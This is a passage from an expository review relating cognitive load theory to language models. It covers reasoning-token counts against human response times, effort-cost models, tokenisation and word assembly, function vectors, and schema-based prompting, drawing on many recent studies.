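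After correction for multiple tests, CoThinker was significantly better in 16 of 25 comparisons and worse in three. But 13 of the wins were against single agents, and on the reasoning-heavy tasks CoThinker wrote about 20 times as many tokens as an agent that answered directly. No baseline let a single agent write that many tokens, for instance by answering 20 times and taking the most common answer. CoThinker had no significant wins and one loss against the debate with different starting strategies, which is the baseline closest to CoThinker's design without load theory.

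The results also depend on how the answers were scored. CoThinker did significantly better than direct answers in data analysis, even though its raw accuracy was 1.2 points lower. Shang and colleagues divided the scores on each subtask by the weakest model's direct score. This gives great weight to joining tables, because that model scored only 5.4% on it.

All three losses were on instruction-following tasks. Shang and colleagues say this follows from the theory, because these tasks have low intrinsic load and coordination does more harm than good. But they judge the load to be low partly because a single agent already does the tasks well, which is close to what they are trying to explain. Direct answers scored 84% to 87% on these tasks, so there was also less room to improve.

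When Shang and colleagues removed the thinking styles on a set of maths problems, scores fell by 7 to 12 points in all three models tested. Removing the shared summary, which was designed to reduce extraneous load, lowered Qwen3-30B's score by 5.5 points but raised GPT-5 Nano's by 6.4 and GPT-OSS-20B's by 1.2. They found that the GPT models often refused to reveal the intermediate reasoning needed for the summary.

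Much of the design comes from research other than load theory. The thinking styles come from the psychologist Robert Sternberg, the shared summary from work on how groups remember things, and the method of choosing which answers to share from network theory. The known harm from long prompts already justifies summarising and limiting what each agent reads. Load theory adds the idea of a trade-off between dividing up the work and coordinating it, but doesn't specify the best balance, so Shang and colleagues had to find by experiment that two or three shared answers per agent worked best.

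## Reasoning length as a measure of effort

People usually take longer over problems they find hard, so psychologists use response time as a rough measure of how much thinking a problem requires. The length of a reasoning model's chain of thought, counted in tokens, seems to offer a similar measure. Developers train these language models, largely by rewarding correct answers, to write a long chain of thought before they reply, and the models write more for some problems than for others.

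But a task can take a long time without taking much effort, as when someone spends an hour on an easy crossword while half watching television. People find mental effort unpleasant and try to avoid it, so token counts could match people's response times without being a counterpart to their effort.

### What a token costs

To produce a token, a transformer performs roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter, meaning each parameter used to compute that token. Llama 3.1 8B uses all of its 8 billion parameters, so it needs about 16 billion operations per token. DeepSeek-R1 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so it needs about 74 billion operations.

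Attention adds to this, because each head reads every stored key and value. The extra cost per token is about

4 × layers × w × n

where w is the combined length of a layer's query vectors and n is the number of tokens in the context. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a w of 4,096, so attention takes about 0.5 billion operations after 1,000 tokens and 16 billion after 30,000. A token that late in the text costs about twice as much as one near the start.

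Neither calculation includes difficulty, so a standard model can spend more computation on a hard problem only by writing more tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes the same pattern in training. Each token took about as much computation as in ordinary use, but the models wrote over 10,000 tokens per attempt on average, so training took a lot of computation.

Token counts are a reasonable measure of computation within one model but a poor way to compare effort between models, because a wordier model isn't necessarily working harder. Du, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *OckBench*, found that models with similar accuracy could differ fivefold in the tokens they used on the same problem. *Decomposing Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 25 models on the *CogniLoad* logic puzzles and found that wordiness varied ninefold and had little to do with model size.

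### Response times and token counts

Andrea de Varda and colleagues at MIT compared the two measures in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025) by giving people and reasoning models the same problems. They counted the models' tokens instead of timing them because a model's speed depends on its hardware, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains. The study covered seven tasks: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive reasoning and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out the rule that changes one coloured grid into another and applies it to a new grid.

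Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, compared DeepSeek-R1's token counts with people's response times on seven tasks. The correlation averaged 0.57 within tasks and was 0.97 across the seven task averages. The samples ranged from 24 people on 32 syllogisms to 310 people on 84 relational problems.

A correlation of 0.57 means that token counts account for about a third of the variation in response times between problems of the same kind. The correlation of 0.97 is less impressive than it looks because it comes from only seven points. If the tasks were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 0.80 to nearly 1. It is also less impressive because ARC puzzles involve many more steps than simple sums for both people and models.

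The study drew several critical letters. Dujmović argued that people and models, like birds and cars, can behave in correlated ways without working alike. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were describing a regularity, not claiming a shared algorithm. Vankov and colleagues objected that models write long traces even for 2 + 2, which suggests that training has simply taught them to be wordy.

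Hu and Wang tested that objection on two open models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. Harder arithmetic produced more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. Some of these are weak evidence, since a sum with more numbers or digits also takes more tokens to copy out. Carrying is a better test because 27 + 14 requires it and 23 + 14 doesn't, although both have four digits. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the numbers were written in digits but not when they were written in words. GPT-OSS-120B showed a similar pattern, but the smaller model did not. General wordiness doesn't explain that result. The simplest explanation is that carrying adds a step for both people and models.

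### Removing the effect of question length

A long question takes a person longer to read, and a model may restate it before it starts to reason. This alone can make response times and token counts rise together. Suppose a person reads four words per second and a model writes five tokens to restate each word:

| Question | Words | Person: reading + thinking | Model: restating + reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
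| A | 20 | 5 + 1 = 6 seconds | 100 + 50 = 150 tokens |
| B | 20 | 5 + 3 = 8 seconds | 100 + 100 = 200 tokens |
| C | 60 | 15 + 1 = 16 seconds | 300 + 100 = 400 tokens |
| D | 60 | 15 + 3 = 18 seconds | 300 + 50 = 350 tokens |

The totals correlate at 0.95, yet thinking time and reasoning tokens are unrelated. B needs more of both than A, but D needs more thinking and fewer reasoning tokens than C. A partial correlation removes the effect of length:

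r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Here x is response time, y is the token count and z is the number of words. Time and words correlate at 0.98, and tokens and words at 0.97. Their product is 0.95, so the partial correlation is 0.

Arthur (2026) made this correction in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*. Abductive reasoning means finding the best explanation for a set of facts. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance, not that he jumped up in front of everyone. Arthur chose this task because nothing in an item's form shows how hard it is, whereas a model could learn which forms of syllogism are difficult.

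The study gave 120 people 40 items each from a set of 160. Item length correlated with response time at 0.67, so the correction for length was needed. The partial correlations between tokens and response times ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model but wrote out its steps on request, had a partial correlation of 0.20. This was not significantly different from DeepSeek-R1's 0.33, so the study doesn't clearly show that training a model to reason produces the correlation.

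A single run of a model also gives a noisy measure. When Arthur sampled GPT-OSS-20B's tokens more randomly and averaged 25 runs, the model's partial correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55.

### Judgments without a right answer

Models learn to reason mostly on problems with checkable answers, so *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) tests whether humans and models also respond similarly to difficulty in matters of judgment. Davidson showed 1,854 people pairs of invented social media posts and asked which post was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Each person judged 15 pairs, and six reasoning models judged the same pairs.

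Davidson set the difficulty of choosing between two posts in advance. The choice is easy if only one post contains a racist slur, but if both contain the same slur, a person has to consider other things, such as the topic or the replies. People took about 31% longer over pairs with the same slur, and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning tokens. Post length is unlikely to explain these differences because the posts were similar in length.

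For individual decisions, the correlation between response time and token count was only 0.15 to 0.19. It rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged the decisions for each combination of offensive language. The seven categories of language form 28 combinations, each with nearly 1,000 decisions on average, so averaging removes most of the variation between people and between posts. The high correlations show that the same kinds of case are demanding for people and models, but the length of a chain of thought poorly predicts how long any one person will take over a particular case.

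Davidson accepts that the models may have learned a general habit of writing more about ambiguous comparisons. Such a habit would still help a moderator pick out difficult cases, even if it had little in common with human thinking.

People also tend to take longer on judgments they disagree about. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how likely one statement was given another, such as bad traffic given an accident on the highway. Response times had a correlation of 0.31 with the spread of people's ratings. Response time in tasks like these may therefore partly reflect uncertainty, not just the number of reasoning steps.

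### Made-up words

The match was mostly absent in *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026). Pseudowords are strings that look like words but have no established meaning. In one experiment, 60 Italian speakers saw a real word and chose which of two pseudowords was closer to it in meaning. For example, they chose between "enfi" and "mavinchi" for "alcolismo" (alcoholism). In another, 60 different people matched a pseudoword to one of two real words. Each experiment had 50 items.

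Chen and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini with two prompts in each experiment, which gave eight correlations between tokens and response times. Only one, 0.28 for o4-mini, was statistically reliable. If the tests were independent and there were no real relationship, at least one such result would still appear about a third of the time. But with only 50 items, a weak correlation, such as the 0.2 that was the lowest in Arthur's study, could easily go undetected.

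The models also did badly at predicting which pseudowords people would choose, which Chen and colleagues suggest is partly because of how models split words into tokens. GPT-4o's tokeniser divides "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", which may hide letter patterns that suggest a meaning to an Italian reader. If a model can't use the cues that make an item easy or hard for people, there is little reason to expect it to write more on the items people find hard.

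### Layer-by-layer processing

Token counts say nothing about a model that answers immediately. Jennifer Hu, Michael Lepori and Michael Franke looked for a measure within a single pass through the layers in *Signatures of Human-like Processing in Transformer Forward Passes* (2025). Researchers can apply a model's output step to the vectors from earlier layers to see how its prediction develops. Suppose a five-layer model answers two questions, and its uncertainty after each layer, measured as entropy, is as follows:

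| Question | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.4 |
| Hard | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 9.8 |

The model's final confidence is the same for both answers, but it reaches the second one in a later layer. The total over the layers reflects this difference, which can't be seen in the final output.

In five studies of language and images, measures of this kind improved predictions of people's accuracy and of signs of difficulty, such as slower responses, over those based on the model's output alone. The Decoder's *Transformer models show surprising parallels to human thinking, study finds* reports that uncertainty summed over the layers predicted people's accuracy and response times particularly well for images.

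These results come closer to measuring the process than a token count does, but they are still correlations. They also don't measure effort in the sense of how much computation the model uses. The model runs every layer and performs the same number of operations for both questions, so settling later takes no extra computation.

### Right and wrong answers to the same problem

People and models may both spend longer on hard problems but differ in when they persist. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) used de Varda and colleagues' data to compare successful and failed attempts at the same problem. The main test used 400 ARC puzzles and 4,091 human attempts.

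Puzzles that took people longer also tended to produce longer traces from reasoning models, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. But on the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' successful attempts were about 21% shorter than their failed ones. Some people failed after doing very little, with a median of 16 changes to the grid in the fastest quarter of failed attempts, compared with 79 in the slowest. The models' failed traces contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful traces of the same length.

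The results for the intuitive reasoning task went in the same directions, although the difference for people wasn't statistically significant. When Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts at relational reasoning were longer than failed ones for both, but each model made only five to eight errors.

The data contain only one attempt per model at each problem, so Wang could compare different models on the same puzzle but not one model's successful and failed attempts at it. The four models with the most ARC data got 80% to 95% of the puzzles wrong, so many of their failures may have been on puzzles they had little chance of solving. People often give up on such puzzles, which makes the length of the models' failed attempts more striking.

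### Shorter reasoning near the point of failure

Models sometimes write less when a problem becomes too hard. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty could be increased step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the size at which their accuracy fell to zero, even though they had plenty of their token budget left.

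This looks like how learners reduce their effort once success seems impossible. It doesn't necessarily contradict Wang's results, because Shojaee and colleagues compared puzzles of different sizes, whereas Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle.

Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), raised two objections to the scoring. First, a tower of n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks need 32,767. At around ten tokens per move, that solution would take more than 300,000 tokens, but the limit was 64,000. Second, a river-crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, yet the models scored zero for failing to solve it.

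Both objections are correct, but neither explains all the failures. The solution for 10 disks would take about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit, and the models failed there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, repeated the tests with both objections in mind. Reasoning models still began to fail at about eight disks, but they solved solvable river crossings with more than 100 pairs.

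These accuracy results don't show why the reasoning got shorter. A model might detect that it is unlikely to succeed and stop, which would resemble a person giving up. It might also switch from listing moves to describing a general method because the full answer would be very long, which would be sensible and wouldn't require estimating its chance of success. The models in the original study date from early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

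### When more reasoning doesn't help

If the number of reasoning tokens measured useful effort, more tokens should improve the answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,023 responses from a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Wrong answers contained twice as many words such as "wait", "hmm" and "however" as right ones.

That comparison can't show that the words cause errors, because harder problems may lead to both more hesitation and more mistakes. Ding and colleagues therefore made the model much less likely to produce these words. Its responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter, with little loss of accuracy on a set of competition maths problems. In another test, they inserted a single "wait" into responses that contained none, which raised the probability of another "wait" over the next 20 tokens about a hundredfold. Some of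 the model's apparent hesitation therefore results from its earlier use of these words, not from the difficulty of the problem.

Other experiments suggest that much of a long trace can be unnecessary. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compared several attempts without reasoning to one attempt with full reasoning. On MiniF2F, a set of formal proof problems, the short attempts solved 36.4% with about 190,000 tokens in total, and full reasoning solved 34.8% with about 744,000. This method works best when a program can check the proofs, because otherwise someone has to decide which attempt to trust.

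The clearest evidence that longer reasoning can do harm comes from varying how long a model reasons about the same questions. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) reports tasks on which longer reasoning lowered accuracy. One type combined a simple counting question, such as how many fruits someone has, with irrelevant details. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more these details distracted them. People can overthink too, but because the models used the information worse as they produced more tokens, token count would be a misleading measure of productive effort.

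### Effort as a cost

Psychologists explain mental effort as a trade between costs and rewards. Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen set out one account in *The Expected Value of Control* (2013). For each level of control c that a person could commit to a task, the theory gives a value:

EVC(c) = Σ_i P(outcome_i | c) × value_i − cost(c)

The person chooses the level of effort with the highest value. Suppose a quick check of a form gives someone a 70% chance of a £10 refund and takes mental effort they would pay £1 to avoid, while a careful check gives a 90% chance and takes effort they would pay £4 to avoid. The quick check is worth £6 and the careful one £5, so the person checks quickly. If the refund doubles, the quick check is worth £13 and the careful one £14, so the person checks carefully.

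Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013 that a task feels effortful because it takes up mental processes that a person could use for something else. Someone filling in a tax form, for example, can't use the same processes for a conversation or a daydream. In their account, the feeling of effort signals that another activity might be a better use of those processes.

Researchers can measure how much people want to avoid mental effort by offering them money for it. In a 2013 study by Andrew Westbrook and colleagues, people chose between repeating a hard version of the n-back task for more money and an easy version for less. They gave up more money to avoid the hard version as n increased. Evidence of a counterpart in models would need to show a similar trade-off, which a correlation between the number of tokens a model generates and the seconds a person takes can't establish.

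Wang applies the same idea to each further step of thinking. It is worth continuing when

E[V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) | s_t] − κ > 0

where s_t is the state of the work after t steps, V is the value of stopping there with the best available answer, and κ is the cost of one more step. People may fail quickly on a puzzle because they expect little from further work. A model may continue because its training makes another step seem likely to help, or because training rewarded long responses. Wang suggests assigning different token budgets at random to repeated attempts at the same problem, to find out when extra reasoning stops improving the chance of success.

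### Effort settings and length penalties

Developers already sell reasoning through a setting called "effort". In OpenAI's reasoning models it runs from "none" to "max", and users pay for reasoning tokens as output, as *Exstill* (2026) describes. The user decides how much reasoning to buy, so the setting by itself is only a budget.

Effort settings also have very different effects. Hu and Wang ran the two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort on six tasks. Token counts hardly changed on arithmetic and changed only modestly on the other tasks. The correlation between token counts and people's response times across the tasks stayed at about 0.89 at every setting. Hu and Wang conclude that training fixes how the models distribute their tokens and that the setting only limits how many they use. But they also say that a stable correlation would be uninformative if the setting didn't change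 the amount of reasoning, and in their experiment the amount changed little. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive.

GPT-5 responded much more strongly to its effort setting in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, which examined how the presentation of options affects a model's choices. In one condition, low effort cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal effort, and medium effort more than 100 times as much. A setting can therefore change how much a model writes, but this alone doesn't rule out length as a measure of effort, since a person who works harder because someone told them to is still making more effort.

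Training with a length penalty is a better candidate for a counterpart. In a simple version, the model receives

reward = C − λT

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, T is the number of tokens and λ is the penalty per token. If λ is 0.0001, another 1,000 tokens cost 0.1. They increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. This is Wang's rule with λ in place of κ. Training that rewards only correct answers gives a model no such reason to stop, which could explain why models persist on puzzles they fail.

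Researchers could use Wang's method to test whether a model trained with the penalty has learned this trade-off well. If it has, it should write little on problems it is very unlikely to solve, so its failed attempts should often be short, as people's are. A model that had only learned to write less would shorten its attempts whatever their chance of success.

Training seems to affect how models distribute their tokens. Hu and Wang describe an earlier experiment in which models learned to imitate the written reasoning of other models. These models still wrote long traces, but their average correlation with human response times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes research that trained models so that their thinking time on combined problems would match the sum of their times on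 the separate problems. This also improved traits that the researchers had not trained directly, although their benchmark began with only 40 tasks.

A penalty applied in training still differs from one that applies during the task. Once training ends, changing λ has no effect, and the model keeps the habits it learned even if tokens become ten times as expensive. People can respond immediately to a new reward or a tempting alternative. To test whether models do anything similar, researchers could adapt Westbrook's experiment by letting a model choose between a short task with a small reward and a long one with a larger reward, and varying the lengths and rewards.

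Opportunity cost, which Kurzban describes in terms of the other tasks a person gives up, is even harder to find in a language model. When a model writes another 10,000 tokens, the provider uses chips that could have served other customers, but the model doesn't give up another task of its own. The nearest equivalent is probably space in the context window, since filling it with reasoning leaves less room for the rest of the work.

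## Schemas and chunks

Cognitive load theory attributes experts' skill to their schemas. Language models also do better on material that resembles their training examples, as does almost any system that learns from examples, so this alone doesn't show that the models have schemas.

### Schemas in people

In people, schemas compress many elements into one, fill gaps in memory with what is typical, and distort memory towards what the person expects.

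The classic evidence for compression comes from chess. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a good amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each. The master then put about 16 pieces back in the right place, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner. Chase and Simon concluded that the master remembered familiar groups of pieces as single chunks. They tested only three players, and later studies found that masters do slightly better than weaker players even on random boards.

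William Brewer and James Treyens studied gap-filling in 1981. They had 30 people wait briefly in an office, then asked them in another room what the office contained. Nearly everyone remembered the desk and chair. Nine people remembered books, although there were none.

In *Remembering* (1932), Frederic Bartlett described how English readers distorted a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", when they retold it. Canoes became boats, and seal hunting became fishing. Bartlett relied more on examples like these than on statistics.

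Schemas also affect which kind of teaching works. Kalyuga and his colleagues found that inexperienced trainees learned more about electrical circuits from worked examples than from solving problems, but the advantage reversed as they gained experience, which is called the expertise-reversal effect. The usual explanation is that experts already have a schema for the solution, so they waste working memory relating the extra guidance to what they know.

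### Knowledge of what is common

A language model's simplest counterpart to a schema is the statistical knowledge in its weights. Researchers measure this knowledge by the probability the model assigns to a piece of text.

This knowledge affects how language models decode shift ciphers, a task that shouldn't require it. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns "stay" into "fgnl". The decoding steps are the same for common and unusual messages, but in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), GPT-4 sometimes wrote a well-known saying, such as "We are what we repeatedly do", instead of the real message. It also added words about decryption to messages on other subjects, probably because the instructions mentioned ciphers.

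Writing out the steps helps but doesn't remove this bias. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that GPT-4 got nothing right at most cipher shifts when it answered directly, and 32% on average when it worked letter by letter. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated the earlier tests on an early version of o1. The model's accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable, and it tended to write more reasoning tokens for the improbable ones.

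A simple calculation shows how the bias could arise. Suppose the coded letters favour an unusual message over a common saying by 20 to 1, because the model isn't quite certain of its decoding. If training has made the saying 100 times as probable in advance, then

odds for the saying = 100 × 1/20 = 5

and the model will probably write the saying. When the real message is the common one, the same bias corrects decoding errors. Statistical knowledge can therefore both fill gaps and distort. Models also falsely recognise unseen words that are related to words on a list, as *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* reports. But this knowledge doesn't compress anything, because familiar text takes up no less of the cache.

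### When word knowledge interferes

In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Han-yu Wang (2026) measured distortion more precisely with a version of the Stroop task. In the original task, people name a word's ink colour, and they are slower when the word "red" appears in blue ink. In Wang's version, a prompt might define "doctor" as "forest" and then ask for a word related to "doctor". The right answer is "forest", but the usual meaning of "doctor" favours "hospital". A control prompt gives the same definition to a word with weaker associations, such as "class".

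Wang scored each prompt by

S = ln P(forest) − ln P(hospital)

and defined interference as S for the control minus S for the conflicting prompt. In one version of Gemma 2 2B, S averaged 16.64 with control words and 8.03 with "doctor", so the interference was 8.61. A score of 8.03 still makes "forest" about 3,000 times as likely as "hospital". A test that only counted right answers would have missed the effect.

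Average interference ranged from 1.31 to 2.71 across the 11 models, which had 1 to 9 billion parameters. Wang also measured how strongly each model preferred "hospital" when the prompt had no definition. In three of the four kinds of item, each extra unit of preference predicted between 0.15 and 0.20 more units of interference.

The exception was defining a word as its antonym, such as "small" as "big". In those cases, the strength of the preference made no significant difference, possibly because the prompts asked for a synonym instead of a related word.

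The explanation isn't circular, because Wang measured word knowledge in a separate prompt. A person who knows a word well might have the same trouble with a new definition, but Wang didn't test people.

In five of the smaller models, Wang copied activations from control prompts into conflicting prompts. Copying them at the defined word, its new meaning and the later question word restored 92% to 106% of the lost preference for the right answer. When the activation for the new meaning came from a different item, the familiar answer still lost support, but the right answer lost even more, so suppressing the old association isn't enough to make a definition work. The experiment used only antonyms, so it doesn't explain why stronger word knowledge causes more interference with the other items.

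### Tokens as chunks

Tokens look like chunks because each one can stand for several letters. Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text. It might merge "t" and "h" into "th", then "th" and "e" into "the". Common words usually become one token, while rare words stay split into several.

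Researchers can measure this compression by counting tokens, and it saves space in the cache. But developers fix the vocabulary before training the model, so practice can't make its tokens larger the way it made Smith's chunks of binary digits larger.

Tokens also reflect how often sequences of characters occur, not what they mean. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) points out that Llama 2 7B splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The model uses two tokens for "Hawaii" but four for "hawaii". Tokens don't fill gaps or distort the text, because the software can turn them back into exactly the original.

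### Words assembled inside the model

A model that receives "northeastern" as the tokens "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" has to combine them into one word. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to identify the current token and nearby ones from the residual stream in two Llama models. At the last token of a name or a split word, the probes' accuracy for the current and earlier tokens dropped sharply in the early layers, which did not happen at other tokens. They suggest that the model overwrites the pieces as it forms a representation of the whole.

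They then used this drop to search 500 Wikipedia articles for the units that each model treats as words. For Llama 2 7B, the method found about 1,800 sequences, but only 45% of them were names or split words. It also found fewer than 2% of the split words in the text, so it can't reliably count a model's chunks.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) measured the assembly more directly. They took words that a model normally reads as one token, split them in two, and used cosine similarity to compare the vector at the second piece with the vector for the intact word. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In Llama 2 7B, the similarity was 0.91 for "po" + "or" but only 0.48 for "err" + "or".

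The score predicted how the model would continue a split word. Among the 20% of words with the highest scores, the model's most likely next token was the same after the split word as after the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% among the lowest-scoring 20%. After "ad" + "vanced", the model predicted continuations such as "technology". After "advance" + "d", it predicted "raft", as if the "d" had started the word "draft".

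To find the mechanism, Busigin and Pinter copied activations from well-assembled words into badly assembled ones. Most of the assembly began in the second of the model's 32 layers, where attention copied a signal from the first piece and the feed-forward network combined it with the second. Copying the attention output closed 53% of the gap when the words differed only in the first piece, and copying the feed-forward output closed 53% when they differed only in the second. Twelve models worked in a similar way, although some took more layers. Busigin and Pinter split only words that have their own token so that they could compare each with its intact version, but this meant they didn't test words the model always reads in pieces.

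This is a form of compression, because later layers can read a whole word from one position. It doesn't free any space, because the keys and values of the earlier pieces stay in the cache. Assembling the word also uses some of the model's layers. Feucht and colleagues suggest that a model may recognise the Eiffel Tower before the end of the name, which would be gap-filling, but they didn't test this.

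Gurnee and colleagues had Claude read lists of words from one category, and its workspace soon included words it hadn't read yet. This came closer to showing a schema that both compresses information and fills gaps.

### Function vectors

When a prompt gives the pairs "hot, cold" and "big, small" and then the word "clean", a model can infer that it should answer "dirty". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) looked for the part of the model that carries the inferred task.

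They recorded each attention head's average output on prompts with correct examples. Then they ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The function vector for a task t is the sum over the set A of most influential heads:

v_t = Σ_{a ∈ A} ā_t

where ā_t is a head's average output on that task. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they used only 10 of the 448 heads.

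Finally, they gave the model prompts with no examples and added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, such as giving antonyms and naming capitals.

| Model | No examples | No examples, vector added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The test included only questions that the model answered correctly when it had ten examples. So a single vector had much of the effect of ten examples, but not all of it.

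That is compression, but a schema for opposites should also stay the same however the question is asked. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In one test, where the model had to complete "salty", an antonym vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French examples made the beginnings of French words more likely, and one from multiple-choice examples raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

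Opiełka and colleagues also built "concept vectors" from the heads whose outputs were most alike for the same relation across formats. These vectors raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whichever format they came from, but they usually had less effect than function vectors when the formats matched. The two sets of heads barely overlapped, so the most consistent representation of a relation is not the one that mainly drives the answer.

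Function vectors work better in some models than in others. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that they worked mainly when taken from the colon just before an answer, and it reports failed attempts to make them work in Gemma 3 without examples.

A function vector would be better described as a reminder of which task to do than as a schema. It triggers a skill that the weights already contain. Unlike the office schema, which supplied books, it doesn't supply typical details, and the experiments don't show it distorting what a model remembers. It also disappears with the prompt, so forming one isn't the lasting learning that germane load is meant to describe.

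### Whether familiarity frees capacity

In cognitive load theory, schemas matter mainly because they free working memory for other work. McCoy and colleagues' results fit this idea because o1 used fewer tokens when the answer was familiar. It also used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letter of each word than from the first, although it got almost every answer right in both versions.

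*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports a similar test on planning puzzles, comparing ordinary puzzles with versions in which arbitrary symbols replace every meaningful name. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the ordinary puzzles and none of the disguised ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did only modestly worse on the disguised ones, but it wrote many more reasoning tokens and sometimes reached the limit of 65,536.

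In its reasoning, the model often identified the original puzzle from the structure alone. For example, it recognised Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a grid, although none of the usual words remained. So a model can find relevant knowledge by structure as well as by wording, which a schema should allow. This also means the disguise didn't make the puzzles fully unfamiliar.

Names chosen to disrupt planning can be harder for models than arbitrary names. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) searched for the most damaging replacement names, and strong models became substantially worse at planning. They failed even when they could partly identify what the symbols originally meant. The paper tested only a few models because of the cost.

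Extra reasoning doesn't always make up for unfamiliarity. *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026) reports that GPT-5 used more tokens on small programs in an unfamiliar form than in their usual one. Raising the token limit didn't enable it to solve the unfamiliar versions. If the unfamiliar form only added work, a higher limit should have helped more.

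These experiments show that familiar material is easier and often takes fewer tokens. They don't show that it frees capacity for something else, because they measured performance only on the familiar or unfamiliar task. A model may write less about a familiar puzzle because it has less to translate or because it remembers a solution. A better test would add an unrelated task, such as keeping a running total without writing it down, and check whether the model tracks the total more accurately when the puzzle is familiar than when it is disguised. Researchers could adapt Emura and Sugawara's method of putting sums inside sentences to do this.

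### Schemas that people write

Some researchers use "schema" for text that they, or a program they designed, give the model. *Schema for In-Context Learning* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) begins with a 1972 experiment in which John Bransford and Marcia Johnson read people a vague passage about doing laundry. People who were told the topic beforehand recalled about twice as many ideas as those who were told afterwards or not at all.

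Chen and colleagues gave the passage to Llama 3.1 8B with and without the words "Washing Machine" at the start. They report that attention became more concentrated when those words were present, with some attention heads linking them to vague terms in the passage. They conclude that activating a schema has a measurable effect inside the model. But they also asked the model to choose between "Laundry" and "Dishwashing" in the prompt without those words, so that prompt already mentioned the topic. They also measured attention instead of recall, the measure Bransford and Johnson used.

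In their main method, schema-activated in-context learning, the model first lists the facts and properties relevant to a question. It then receives a solved example with a similar list, revises its own list, and answers. They compared this with giving the model the same example alone or with step-by-step reasoning. The table shows average accuracy for seven models on multiple-choice questions.

| Subject | Example only | Example and reasoning | Schema method |
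|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 45.5% | 46.1% | 51.0% |
| Statistics | 44.4% | 44.7% | 51.1% |
| Finance | 36.7% | 36.0% | 40.3% |

The gains over step-by-step reasoning were statistically significant in all three subjects, and the method helped five of the seven models. But GPT-4o had written the examples from the test questions and their answers, and the gain was largest, at 6.5 points, when the example was closest to the question. Every method received the same example, so this overlap doesn't explain the gain by itself, but it may have helped any method that made the model compare the example with the question carefully.

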